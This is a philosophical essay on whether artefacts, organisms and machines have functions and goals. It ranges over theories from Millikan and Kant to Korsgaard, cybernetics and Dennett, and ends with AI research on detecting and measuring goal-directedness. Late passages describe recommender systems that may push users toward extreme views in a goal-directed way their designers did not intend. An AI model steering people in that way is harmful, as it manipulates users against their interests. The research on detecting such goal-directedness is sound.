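Millikan's theory of content starts with what a sign is used for instead of what usually causes it. She distinguishes the *producer* of a sign from its *consumer*, the animal or mechanism that responds to it. *Teleosemantics* explains the idea with monkeys that have different alarm calls for different predators. The leopard call makes them run into the trees, the eagle call makes them look up, and the snake call makes them look down. Each call is true when the listeners' response would help them survive. So the eagle call means that an eagle is nearby, and it could keep that meaning even if most of the calls were false alarms.

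This suggests an answer to Stich's question about the rat. Pressing the lever is useful when it will produce food, so the brain state presumably represents that food is available, not just that the light is on. The theory may not remove every ambiguity. Stich also describes a dog whose master fumbles with the lock and beats the dog when he is drunk. When the dog hears the fumbling, it hides in the basement. Hiding is useful because a beating is coming, but it is hard to say whether the dog's inner state represents the beating, the drunkenness or the master's bad mood.

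The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories on which a representation's content depends on the functions of whatever uses or produces it. These theories make function more basic than content. A kidney has a function without representing anything. A representation also requires a sign with a function, such as Dretske's indicator or the call that Millikan's consumer responds to.

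*Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons* sets a higher standard for having intentional states. It argues that plants and wasps act for the sake of ends without having beliefs or desires. It attributes beliefs and desires to animals such as lions, which can respond flexibly to new situations and correct their mistakes. Reliability isn't the criterion, since an iron bar responds to damp air more dependably than a lion responds to a buffalo, yet rusting serves no goal of the bar's. On this view, anything that has desires must also have ends.

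A clock that chimes the hours has a function and, on the less demanding theories, a little representation too. A wheel turns in step with the hour hand and releases the hammer at the right moment. For Dretske, the wheel's position represents the hour because the clockmaker gave it the job of indicating the hour. Millikan could treat the wheel as the producer of a representation and the striking mechanism as its consumer, whose strokes are appropriate only if the wheel is in step with the time. For Searle, the clock has at most derived content, like a sentence or a map. By the lion's standard, it has no intentional states, because a clock that strikes eleven at twelve does nothing to correct itself.

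Even on the generous views, the clock represents the time but not the result its chiming is for. The wheel may stand for eight o'clock, but nothing in an ordinary alarm clock represents whether the sleeper is awake, and its mechanism is in the same state whether she gets up or sleeps through the bell. An engineer could add a sensor under the mattress that made the bell grow louder until she got up. The clock would then have an inner state that represented whether it had woken her, but on Dretske's account that state would get its function from the engineer, unless the clock had learned for itself what to use the sensor's signal for.

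## Whether only self-maintaining things can fail by their own standard

An alarm clock with a sensor under the mattress may respond to whether the sleeper has got up, but it can't repair its own worn wheels. Immanuel Kant thought this inability set machines apart from living things. In section 65 of the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he grants that each part of a watch is there for the sake of the others, since one wheel moves the next. But the wheels don't make other wheels, nor does the watch make other watches. A watch also can't replace a lost part or put itself right when it goes wrong. An organism can do a good deal of this. A tree, for example, grows its own leaves, which in turn feed it. Kant concludes that the cause of a watch lies outside it, in someone who had an idea of the whole, whereas the parts of an organism produce one another.

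Kant thought we have to judge organisms as if they had ends, but he denied that this amounts to knowing that nature has purposes. Some recent philosophers go further and hold that a thing that maintains itself has a standard of its own, so it can fail even if nobody wanted anything from it. A few add that nothing else has such a standard, and only this stronger claim implies that a clock can't fail by a standard of its own.

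### From the wall to the animal

Fyfe defends the stronger claim. He starts from Cummins's theory of function and needs a way to decide which of a system's capacities matter. A wall helps a house give shelter and also helps it cast a shadow. The wall is for shelter only because the house is for shelter, and the house is for shelter only because some animal lives in it and needs to stay warm and dry. If the animal got its purpose from something larger, we would have to ask what that was for, and so on without end.

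For Fyfe, the chain has to stop at something whose goal is to maintain itself. An animal's legs take it to food, and the food keeps its legs working. Because the animal's parts and activities work towards keeping it alive, we can tell which of its capacities matter without looking beyond it. Walls, houses and clocks have functions only through their place in the life of something that maintains itself. He therefore holds that when the alarm doesn't go off at eight, it is the sleeper who has failed to wake up by means of the clock, not the clock that has failed.

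On this argument, a thing can get its purpose from a living thing that planned nothing. A swallow's nest is for holding eggs because of what swallows need, even if no swallow ever had an idea of a nest. The argument therefore goes further than the familiar point that artefacts get their purposes from minds.

Korsgaard, by contrast, says outright that the silent clock has failed. Fyfe quotes her but doesn't accept that artefacts are capable of intentional movements "all by themselves". A compromise is possible, because a heart can't do anything all by itself either. It pumps blood in a living animal, and according to the argument about the wall, it has a function only because the animal maintains itself. Yet a heart that stops has failed, and we attribute that failure to the heart itself. So a thing can fail even though its standard comes from a larger whole, and it is unclear why an alarm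 clock should be different. The argument shows that the clock's standard depends on the sleeper, but the silence may still be the clock's failure.

One answer is that the heart, unlike the sleeper's clock, is part of the animal that grows and feeds it. But the sleeper didn't grow her pacemaker either, and her body can't repair it. If the pacemaker stops, it has surely failed. She also maintains her clock a little by changing its battery, and the clock wakes her for the job that pays for batteries. If there is a distinction between a living thing's parts and the equipment it uses, it is too unclear to settle what can fail.

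The chain might also end in something other than self-maintenance. The wall of a tomb holds up a roof over a dead person, who no longer maintains anything. The tomb is for honouring the dead, and the mourners may have ruined themselves to build it. A causal theorist would say the chain ends in what the mourners wanted. A defender of Fyfe could answer that honouring the dead is part of how human beings live, but "maintaining itself" would then have to cover much more than staying alive.

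If the argument is right, though, having a designer does not by itself stop a thing from having purposes of its own, which helps the case for machines. Fyfe adapts an example from Michael Thompson in which a divine mind creates a form of life for its pink fur. In Fyfe's version, the creature is a bird and the creator wants its pink feathers. The creator would be satisfied if the birds died on the spot. But the birds eat, fly and raise chicks, and their feathers do whatever feathers do in the life of such a bird. The creator's plan explains why there are birds, but on this argument it has no bearing on whether a wing has failed.

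### What is good for a clock

Oil is good for a clock, but it would be odd to give a clock oil for the clock's own sake. Korsgaard offers an explanation in *The Human Good*, a lecture handout. She counts one thing as good for another if it tends to maintain or promote the other's ability to serve its function. Oil passes this test for a clock, and so does sunlight for a fern, but the two functions differ. A clock functions by using wheels to show the time. An organism's function, she says, following Aristotle, is to maintain its own form. Ordinarily, all it does is rebuild itself as it constantly wears out and pass on its form when it reproduces.

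Korsgaard's *On Having a Good* (2014) also discusses goods in a stronger sense. These *final* goods are things that can seem worth pursuing from an agent's own point of view. She adds that valuing comes before value, because final goods exist only if some things seem worth pursuing to agents. A clock has no point of view, so oil can help it function without being a final good for it.

In animals the two kinds of good are linked. According to Korsgaard, an animal maintains itself by moving around and perceiving things, so it has to find what is good for it attractive and what is bad for it unpleasant. A thirsty antelope functions better after drinking, and it also wants the water and enjoys it.

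Plants also maintain themselves, but Korsgaard calls a plant "a Something" and reserves "a Someone" for things with a point of view, beginning with animals. So a thing can maintain itself without having final goods. A wilting fern has failed to maintain itself, though nothing matters to it. This suggests that we shouldn't deny that clocks fail merely because nothing matters to them.

The fern also poses another problem for her view. She says that the concept of a function belongs to the perspective of agency, and that acting organisms can see their own forms as having purposes. That may explain how an antelope's body has a function from the antelope's point of view, but a fern has no point of view. If the purpose of its form has to come from someone else's perspective, the fern is in much the same position as the clock.

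Korsgaard's more recent work makes artefacts depend on living things even more explicitly. *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, a 2025 manuscript, argues that everything good is good for someone, meaning, at least primarily, some human being or animal. On this view, goodness began with life. Although we can call a hammer good at pounding nails without mentioning anybody, she argues that it is really good at making a person good at pounding nails. It has to be light as well as heavy, since a person has to swing it, and it would be useless to a fish. Tools are like prosthetic limbs in this respect. She considers cleaning the filter "good for" an air conditioner only by analogy with what is good for someone.

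On this account, a good alarm clock makes a person good at waking up. That is close to saying that the sleeper wakes by means of the clock. But Korsgaard is explaining what makes a tool good, and her explanation doesn't imply that tools can't fail. When an artificial leg buckles and its wearer falls, we say that the leg failed. We have to mention her to explain why the leg should have held, but she did nothing wrong.

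### A more exact definition

In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno proposed a definition of biological function that relies on self-maintenance instead of history. On their *organisational* account, a part has a function if it meets these conditions:

- It helps to maintain the organisation of the system it belongs to.
- That organisation helps to produce and maintain the part.
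- The system produces parts of different kinds, which contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

A heart meets these conditions. It pumps blood around the body, and the body supplies the heart muscle with blood and repairs it. The heart's thump doesn't help keep the animal alive, so thumping isn't one of its functions. An alarm clock, taken by itself, doesn't meet the conditions, because its hammer doesn't help maintain the clock and the clock didn't help make the hammer. This doesn't show that the hammer has no function, since the definition is of biological functions. If lightning created an antelope, its heart and lungs would meet the conditions, and so have functions, as soon as they began to keep each other going, whatever their past.

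A system can have working parts without being able to act. In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde defined an agent as a system that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its surroundings, according to norms set by what it needs to survive. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings through its own activity, rather than depend on an observer to draw its boundary. It must also be a source of activity, as a bacterium is when it swims towards sugar, unlike a speck of dust that drifts the same way. Finally, its activity must be subject to a norm. A leg spasm doesn't meet this condition because it regulates nothing, even though the body powers the movement.

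A candle flame is a good test of these ideas. Its heat melts the wax and turns it into vapour, which the flame burns, and the rising air draws in fresh oxygen. The flame therefore maintains the conditions for its own burning, yet when a draught puts it out, it doesn't seem to have failed at anything. Mossio and his colleagues exclude it because it doesn't make different kinds of parts with different jobs.

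This is the right answer about the flame, but it may not be the right reason. They derive the standard from a self-maintaining system's need to act in certain ways or cease to exist. The flame has that need too, since it must stay hot or go out. If the need is enough for a standard, the flame has one, and if it isn't, adding more kinds of parts doesn't obviously help. They could reply that in a system with different parts, one part can go wrong while the others still depend on it, and that a flame has no such parts. That explains how a part can fail, but it assumes that the survival of the whole counts as a success.

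The account can say that a stopped heart is failing, even though the heart no longer helps to maintain anything. For some minutes the brain and the kidneys are still alive and need blood, which gives us a reason, inside the animal, to say that the heart ought to be pumping. So the heart doesn't have to lose its function just when it fails, as the broken clock did on Cummins's theory. There is no such reason inside a clock, because its wheels turn just as well after the hammer has snapped off. Korsgaard wanted the clock's own organisation to supply a standard that would still apply after a breakdown, and an organism's organisation seems able to do so, at least for a while. Once an antelope is dead, nothing in it needs the heart any more, and it would be strange to say that the dead animal is failing to run.

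### Mules and honeybees

A mule is almost always sterile, but when it goes lame, something has gone wrong with it. So a thing can have a standard of its own without being able to reproduce.

Reproduction is harder to explain. A mare's ovaries release eggs, which does nothing to keep her alive, and pregnancy puts her at some risk. If functions came only from what keeps the individual going, releasing eggs would not be a function of her ovaries, and a mare who never released any would have nothing wrong with her. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno dealt with this in a later paper by treating parent and offspring together as one self-maintaining system that outlasts both. Korsgaard can give a similar answer, because she says that an organism maintains a *form*, and a foal has the same form as its mother.

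A worker honeybee is a stronger case than the mare. If she stings a bear, the barbs hold the sting in its skin, and she dies as she pulls away. Stinging has a success condition, since she could miss or the bear's fur could stop her, but its purpose can't be to keep her alive. The usual reply is that the colony is what maintains itself, and that she defends it.

This solves the problem of the bee but brings back the problem of the clock, because the bee's sting now gets its standard from what it does for something larger, as the clock's ring did. Surely, if the colony failed to drive off the bear, the bee failed too. Fyfe could reply that the bee also has a standard of her own, because she feeds and cleans herself. But by that standard she should have flown away. Her sting fails by the colony's standard, and the failure is still hers.

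People sometimes sacrifice themselves without keeping anyone else alive, as when a climber goes back for a stranger knowing that the storm will probably kill them both. Korsgaard allows for this by arguing that human beings have a second identity to maintain, a "practical identity" made up of the roles and relationships that make our lives seem worth living to us. This identity can conflict with our good as animals, and she thinks it is up to each of us to settle the conflict. A climber who thinks of herself as someone who doesn't leave people behind would fail by that standard if she left the stranger, even if leaving saved her life.

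It describes the climber well, but calling this "self-maintenance" changes the idea considerably. A body that stops taking in food soon ceases to exist, whether or not anyone is watching, while a person who abandons her values may live for another forty years. She fails to maintain an ideal of herself, and an ideal needs a mind to hold it. The organisational account was attractive because it could explain failure without a mind.

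### A robot that looks after itself

A robot mower could find its charging dock, clean its blades and print new wheels when the old ones wore down. It would then do several of the things that Kant said a watch could not do. It wouldn't be an organism, since a factory made its motor and it couldn't make another. But organisms don't make everything they need either; humans, for example, can't make vitamin C. The mower would maintain itself to some extent, and on the organisational view there is no obvious point at which something maintains itself enough to fail by its own standard.

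The mower also doesn't have to keep working in order to go on existing. Its owner can switch it off in October and find it unharmed in April, whereas an animal that stopped all its activity for six months would usually be dead. This difference can't be enough to disqualify the mower, because some living things can pause too. A tardigrade, a microscopic animal, can dry out, suspend almost all its metabolism for years and revive when it gets wet, and it is no less alive when it starts again.

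Thompson's example was supposed to show that a creator's plan doesn't settle what a creature's activities are for. If that is true of the pink birds, it must also be true of the mower. A cow grazes in order to live, but the engineer's reason for including the dock doesn't show that the mower, by contrast, recharges only in order to mow. Anyone who accepts Fyfe's treatment of the birds has to look instead at how the mower now works, and say that it maintains itself too little.

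Suppose engineers remove that obstacle, and the mower makes all its own parts. It would then have a standard of its own, but that standard would be about staying in working order, not about the lawn. If cutting long grass blunted its blades, the mower would do better by its own standard if it stayed in the dock. It would still fail by the standard its owner had in mind when she bought it. So self-maintenance might give a machine a purpose of its own, but it would not turn its makers' purpose into its own. Likewise, if an alarm clock that repaired itself stayed silent at eight, it would fail only by the sleeper's standard, unless waking her helped to keep the clock going.

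### Robots and football teams

There is another way to explain how cutting grass could be the mower's own doing. *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* (McAdam 2007) defends the causal theory of action against the complaint that it leaves out the agent. Michael Bratman and David Velleman answered the complaint by saying more about planning and reflection. McAdam thinks they skipped a more basic question, which is how a movement caused by one part of an animal can be a movement the animal makes. This question already arises for black bears and giraffes, which move themselves without reflecting.

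He answers that things that move themselves have what he calls *constitutive teleology*, meaning that the whole has characteristic ends and the jobs of its parts depend on those ends. A movement belongs to the whole if it comes from a part whose job is to produce behaviour that serves the whole's ends. In an animal, that part is the faculty of desire, which is supposed to track what is good for the animal and make the animal pursue it.

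McAdam applies the same idea to robots and to teams. A quarterback throws the ball, a receiver catches it and runs into the end zone, and the team scores. Only two players did anything, but the rules of the game and the players' positions make their actions count as the whole team's. He compares an animal's form to such rules because the form also gives the parts their roles.

By this test the mower moves itself, because one of its ends is getting the grass short and its steering unit has the job of taking it where the grass is long. When a child pushes it across the lawn, the movement isn't the mower's. None of this requires the mower to keep itself in repair.

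A sports team is the best evidence that a thing needn't maintain itself to fail by its own standard. If a team loses every match of the season, the team itself has failed, whether or not its owner has. Yet the team didn't invent the game, and it may depend on an owner who pays for everything and plans to close it down in the spring. So a standard can apparently count as a thing's own even if others made it and the thing does little to keep itself in existence.

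But a team's members know and accept its rules, whereas the mower's steering unit accepts nothing. If a role exists only because somebody recognises it, the roles of the mower's parts exist because its makers and users recognise them, and the mower's ends are again derived. To avoid this, McAdam can turn to his account of animals, whose parts have roles that nobody assigned. He explains those roles by the life cycle of the animal's kind, which consists of development, self-maintenance and reproduction, but a mower has no such cycle. The mower's case is disputable because it seems to resemble a team in having ends that came from people and an animal in having parts that understand nothing.

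The test may also count too many things as self-movers. An alarm clock has ringing at the set time as its end, and the job of its hammer mechanism is to make it ring, so by this test the clock seems to move itself when it rings. One could accept that the clock is a very simple self-mover, or add a further requirement, such as sensitivity to surroundings.

Tyler Burge looks for the further condition in organisms that have neither desires nor perception. In *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009), he argues that a single-celled paramecium acts when it swims by beating the hair-like cilia on its surface. The whole organism is acting because it coordinates the cilia, but it is not acting when a current sweeps it along. Activities such as eating and swimming away from danger also have functions for the whole organism, and they can go well or badly. Burge calls the standards for how well they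 go *natural norms*, because they apply without anyone setting them or being aware of them.

These norms needn't be the same as staying alive. A rat that eats poisoned bait has succeeded in eating, although the bait will kill it. Philippa Foot, whom Fyfe quotes, holds that the concept of eating is related to nourishment, and that no description of chewing and swallowing alone could identify eating. The rat's case is compatible with this if the connection is between nourishment and eating in general, so that a particular meal can go against the purpose that makes it a meal. Self-maintenance might similarly explain why living things have standards at all, without being the standard for everything they do.

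Burge's examples are organisms, so his view doesn't directly support the claim about the mower. But it makes the comparison harder to dismiss. When a paramecium swims into an obstacle, it backs away, turns a little and swims forward again. A cheap robot vacuum cleaner does almost exactly this when it hits a chair leg, and its control system coordinates both wheels to do it. If only the paramecium is acting, the difference can't lie in how they move.

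## Behavioural and formal tests for having a goal

A robot vacuum cleaner and a paramecium can back away from an obstacle in the same way. Some scientists and philosophers think we can tell whether a thing has a goal just from how it behaves in different circumstances, without asking who made it or whether it has a mind. If they are right, even a machine that lightning had put together in a scrapyard could have a goal, as long as it behaved in the right way.

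### Torpedoes and clocks

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. As Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth then wrote a short paper that became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

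Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed to study a thing through what affects it and what it does to its surroundings, ignoring its inner structure. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They defined a goal as a final condition in which the thing stands in "a definite correlation", in time or space, with another object or event. A torpedo reaches such a condition when it hits a ship.

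They did not think that all machines behave purposefully. A roulette wheel is designed to behave without purpose. Although a clock's designer had a purpose, the clock's movement is merely orderly, because it is not directed at any final condition. But they called a torpedo that seeks its target "intrinsically purposeful".

The torpedo has *negative feedback*, meaning that its distance from the goal controls what it does next. If it steers by the noise of a ship's propellers, noise from the left makes it turn left until the noise is straight ahead. Rosenblueth and his colleagues wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because some signal from the goal has to direct the behaviour at some time. But they also recognised purposeful movements that no signal corrects once they have begun, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for the snake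 to adjust by sight. This is compatible with their claim about feedback if the signal can come before the strike.

An ordinary alarm clock is harder to classify than a clock that only shows the time, because it does have an end point, the ring at eight. But it receives no signal from the sleeper, so by this standard it isn't trying to wake her. An alarm clock with a sensor under the mattress is much more like the torpedo, because it responds to whether she has got up.

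This verdict is consistent with Korsgaard's view that a clock has failed if it strikes eleven at twelve, because a thing can have a standard to meet without steering itself towards it. But if the clock can fail without having a goal in the cybernetic sense, its standard must come from something other than feedback.

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) attacked almost everything in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. The earlier paper defines behaviour as any change in a thing with respect to its surroundings, and Taylor pointed out that a still object would then "behave" whenever the things around it moved. He also noted that the paper defines a goal using the word "correlation" but never defines that word, which ordinarily covers any mutual relationship between two things. This is a serious gap, because a rock that rolls downhill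 and stops against a fence ends up in a definite spatial relationship with the fence. That would count as the rock's goal if the definition didn't also require that its behaviour "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal.

The 1943 paper had admitted that those words were vague. It argued in defence that purpose is a physiological fact in humans, because when we decide to drink from a glass we select the purpose and not the particular muscles. This is an odd defence for a paper that proposed to ignore what goes on inside a thing, since nobody can see from outside which purpose someone has selected.

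Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. As Tugby (2024) reports in *The property of goal-directedness*, they observed that someone might design a weapon that turned out, contrary to his intentions, to be organised so as to kill innocent people. The weapon's goal would then depend on how it was organised, whatever its designer wanted. But we would also say that something had gone wrong with the weapon, and we could not explain what had gone wrong without mentioning the designer's intentions.

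### The marble in the bowl

Later philosophers looked for a pattern of behaviour that did not depend on one kind of mechanism. Ernest Nagel used two criteria. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it can reach that outcome by different routes or from different starting points. It is *persistent* if, within limits, it makes up for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. A falcon meets both criteria because it can reach its prey from anywhere in a field and changes course if the prey moves.

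Neither criterion refers to a mind, a maker or a history. Both also cover systems that hold steady instead of pursuing something. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, describes how a mammal keeps its blood at about 90 per cent water. If the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles change how fast they release water into it.

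A marble in a bowl passes the same test. It rolls to the bottom from any side, and if you push it away, it rolls back. Nobody thinks the marble is trying to reach the bottom. Nagel accepted that if every such system counted as goal-directed, the term would apply to nearly everything and be useless.

Nagel tried to exclude the marble by requiring that the variables governing the system be independent of each other. For a marble in a given bowl, how far someone has pushed it up the side determines how strongly gravity pulls it back. But Bedau finds it hard to say which variables Nagel meant, and every version he tries fails. If the system must have two independent forces that restore it to its goal, then a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath qualifies. Gravity and magnetism both bring the bob back, but adding a magnet can't have given the pendulum a goal.

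Nagel later proposed that the system itself, and not only the laws of nature, must make the corrections match the disturbances. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that controls the speed of a steam engine. If someone disconnects the governor from the engine, the arms can spread to any width at any engine speed, so the match depends on how the parts fit together. Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble in the bowl, because the marble no longer comes back if you smash the bowl.

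Bedau thinks a marble in a bowl lacks a goal because its rolling benefits nothing, not because it is too simple. Suppose an animal had an organ of balance that worked like a marble in a bowl, or a builder used one to check whether a surface was stable. The marble would obey the same physics, but it would be part of a goal-directed system because its rolling would be good for the animal or the builder. This account gives the answer most people want, but it abandons the attempt to define goals by behaviour alone. It also has trouble with machines that are no longer useful. A forgotten torpedo that chases a fishing boat long after the war benefits nobody, yet it still seems to have the goal of hitting the boat.

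Bedau also raises, in passing, an objection that matters more for the question of failure. Suppose an animal's kidneys go wrong, so that its blood settles at 80 per cent water and returns to that level after every disturbance. The system is now plastic and persistent with respect to the wrong level. If plasticity and persistence determine its goal, then its goal is 80 per cent, and the sick animal counts as succeeding.

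### The cat at the mousehole

A system may also never reach its goal. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) describes a machine that chases a moving light but overshoots, overcorrects, and swings more and more widely until it misses. The paper compares the machine to a patient with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand swings so much as he lifts a glass that the water spills before it reaches his mouth. Both are trying and failing, but if we identify goals by the outcomes that behaviour produces, it is hard to say what they are failing to do.

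Israel Scheffler's example, which Tugby discusses, was a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole. No signal can reach the cat from a mouse that isn't there. The cat's crouching would also look the same if it were hoping for a bird. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals, because behaviour that does not reach its goal is consistent with many different goals.

Asking what the cat would have done doesn't fix the problem. It would have chased and caught a mouse if one had come out, which suggests that it was after a mouse. But it would also have gone for a bowl of cream if someone had put one down, and it wasn't waiting for cream.

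The repair can also miss a goal that the cat does have. Suppose the cat is waiting for a mouse, but its owner will offer it salmon the moment one appears. The cat would then ignore the mouse. Tugby considers adding that the cat must stay in the same psychological and physical state while the mouse is there. This deals with the salmon, because the offer changes what the cat wants. It does not deal with a bird of prey that tries to kill its victims but always just wounds them. The bird can fail without any change in its state, and its behaviour would suggest that it aims only to wound.

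Andrew Woodfield proposed asking what would happen if there were no obstacles. But nobody can list every possible obstacle in advance. If an obstacle is instead defined as anything that prevents the outcome, the proposal becomes trivial, because Korsgaard's rock would also have reached the bottom of the hill if nothing had stopped it.

Tugby points out that philosophers had the same trouble with fragility and other dispositions. They tried to define a fragile thing as one that would break if struck, and then found cases in which something was fragile but would not break if struck, or the reverse. Many now treat dispositions as real properties that explain what a thing would do but are not reducible to it. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness might be such a property. The cat could then have a goal whatever its owner was planning, but we would have no test that could settle whether a disputed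 machine has one.

### Goals that help us predict

Daniel Dennett, who held that people's purposes are derived just as a robot's are, approached the question from the observer's point of view. If a robot vacuum cleaner is running out of power, an engineer could work through its circuits to predict what it will do next, but it is much easier to assume that it wants to get back to its dock and knows the way. Dennett called this taking the *intentional stance*. In his view, we are entitled to ascribe goals and beliefs to a thing to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

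This test explains fairly well what is wrong with saying that the marble "wants to be at the bottom", since we could predict its movement just as easily from the shape of the bowl. The test also helps with the cat, because we can use a goal to predict much else that a cat does. A cat that is after mice will choose holes that smell of mice, and will keep doing so on days when it catches nothing.

The intentional stance may seem to make goals depend on the observer. Bedau argues against a related view, that a system has a goal only if somebody takes an interest in the outcome, because there are probably living things that nobody will ever discover, and they still have goals. Dennett can agree, since a prediction can be good even if nobody ever makes it. The more serious worry is that whether attributing a goal improves a prediction depends on what the observer already knows. Someone who could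 follow every circuit in the vacuum cleaner would gain nothing by adding that it wants its dock. Someone who had never heard of gravity might find it very helpful to think that marbles want to be low down.

### If actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its prices to make the largest profit fits this definition, because it would probably change them if it knew that customers had started to care more about price. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a water pipe does not fit, since it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider. The paper uses the rock as an example against definitions that consider only what a thing actually does, because assuming that the rock is trying to stop the water predicts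 the result every time.

In the paper's main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and tries to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it goes the way it intended 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3.

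An experimenter can now swap the two probabilities, either by putting the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time or by leaving the cheese alone and making the ice so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way 75 per cent of the time. In both cases, a mouse that is after the cheese should start going left once it has had enough trials to learn about the change, while a wind-up mouse that always goes right will keep going right.

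The method can also separate ends from means. The mouse adapts to changes in the ice only because where it lands affects whether it gets the cheese. If the experimenter removes that connection, for example by giving the mouse the same amount of cheese wherever it lands, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice. A system's ends are the things it still responds to when they don't lead to anything else.

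By this test a thermostat is not an agent. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reward. Such a system's way of choosing is fixed after training, so it will not adapt to altered surroundings, but training it again in those surroundings would produce a different system.

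The torpedo seems to have the same problem. If a mechanic crosses the wires to its rudder, it will steer away from every ship it detects, and nothing in it will register the error. So a machine that Rosenblueth and colleagues thought intrinsically purposeful turns out to depend on its makers for its purpose. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, and write that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This is a considerable concession for anyone who hoped to find goals without asking about makers. But the process that created a thing need not involve a mind, since it could be natural selection.

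The goal also need not be one that somebody intended. Some researchers worry that systems that recommend videos or articles will push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. One proposed remedy is to have the system aim for the clicks a model of the user predicts, instead of the user's real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build such models from the clicks of past users. If those users had responded differently to what they saw, the model would have predicted different clicks, and the system would have learned to recommend different things. So by their test it could still be influencing people in a goal-directed way, even though its designers were trying to prevent this.

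### Putting a number on it

Most of these tests give a yes or a no, but *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a certain goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

Their simplest example is another mouse, which sees a piece of cheese on its left or right and then goes towards it or away from it. Suppose its goal is to get the cheese. For every possible success rate, we work out how a mouse with that rate would behave if its choices were otherwise as random as possible. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness, and maximising it keeps us from assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its success rate.) We then take the prediction that best fits what the mouse does and measure how much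 better it predicts the mouse's behaviour than a coin toss would.

In slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

MEG = max over m of E [ Σ ( log m(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here *d* is a choice the system makes, *s* is what it can observe when choosing, and *n* is the number of options it has. *m* is one of the predictions based on the goal, and *m*(*d* | *s*) is the probability of that choice under *m*. Σ sums over all the choices, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

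If a mouse goes towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.9. This prediction scores log 0.9, or about −0.105, each time the mouse goes towards the cheese, and log 0.1, or about −2.303, each time it doesn't. The average score is 0.9 × (−0.105) + 0.1 × (−2.303), which is about −0.325. A 50:50 prediction always scores log 0.5, or about −0.693, which is about 0.37 nats lower.

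| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues give the figures for 80 and 100 per cent, and the others follow from the same formula. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. They mention that one could make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance.

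The score is the same whether the cheese is worth one point or a hundred. A system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect, so a cock that crows at every dawn does not count as aiming at the sunrise. Longer tasks allow higher scores because they give a system more chances to show that it isn't choosing at random. For example, ten choices between two options can add up to 6.9 nats.

MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top edge. The agent starts in one top corner and has to reach the other, while a wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. When they made the agent choose at random more often, its score on the measure fell towards zero, as it should.

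They then made the task easier by letting the agent finish on any of up to four squares, and gave it the best possible strategy for doing so. Its score for the official goal fell as the number of squares grew, because success is weaker evidence that an agent was aiming for a goal when many ways of behaving would achieve it. But when they searched for the goal that best predicted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always made for the nearest permitted squares, so its behaviour fitted "reach these nearby squares" better than the goal it had been given. Suppose the wind carries the agent past the nearby squares and it finishes on a permitted square further along. It has succeeded by the official goal and failed by the one that best predicts its behaviour, and we can't tell from the scores which of these matters.

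### What the observer chooses

Anyone using these measures has to decide what to look at. MacDermott and colleagues warn that if we look at a system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same circumstances can get the highest possible score, because we can say that its goal was to do what it did. They therefore think it would not be very informative to measure how strongly a language model aims at the text it writes. If we leave out what a system is really aiming at, its score may be misleadingly low. The score can also change if we record a result in more detail, such as how much cheese the mouse got instead of only whether it got any.

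They conclude that the score measures the evidence that a set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence doesn't always mean a lack of goal-directedness. This is a good answer to the objection that goals exist only in an observer's interpretation. A doctor also chooses whether to take a patient's temperature or her blood pressure, and that choice doesn't make her fever any less real. But we can tell in other ways whether someone is ill. If predictive success is what makes it true that a thing has a goal, as Dennett seems to think, it is less clear what the score is evidence for.

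Kenton and colleagues face a similar difficulty over how finely to describe a system. Some trained systems have an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. In a detailed description, the actor is an agent that follows the critic's advice and the critic is a second agent that tries to give accurate advice, while in a coarser description there is only one agent, which seeks reward.

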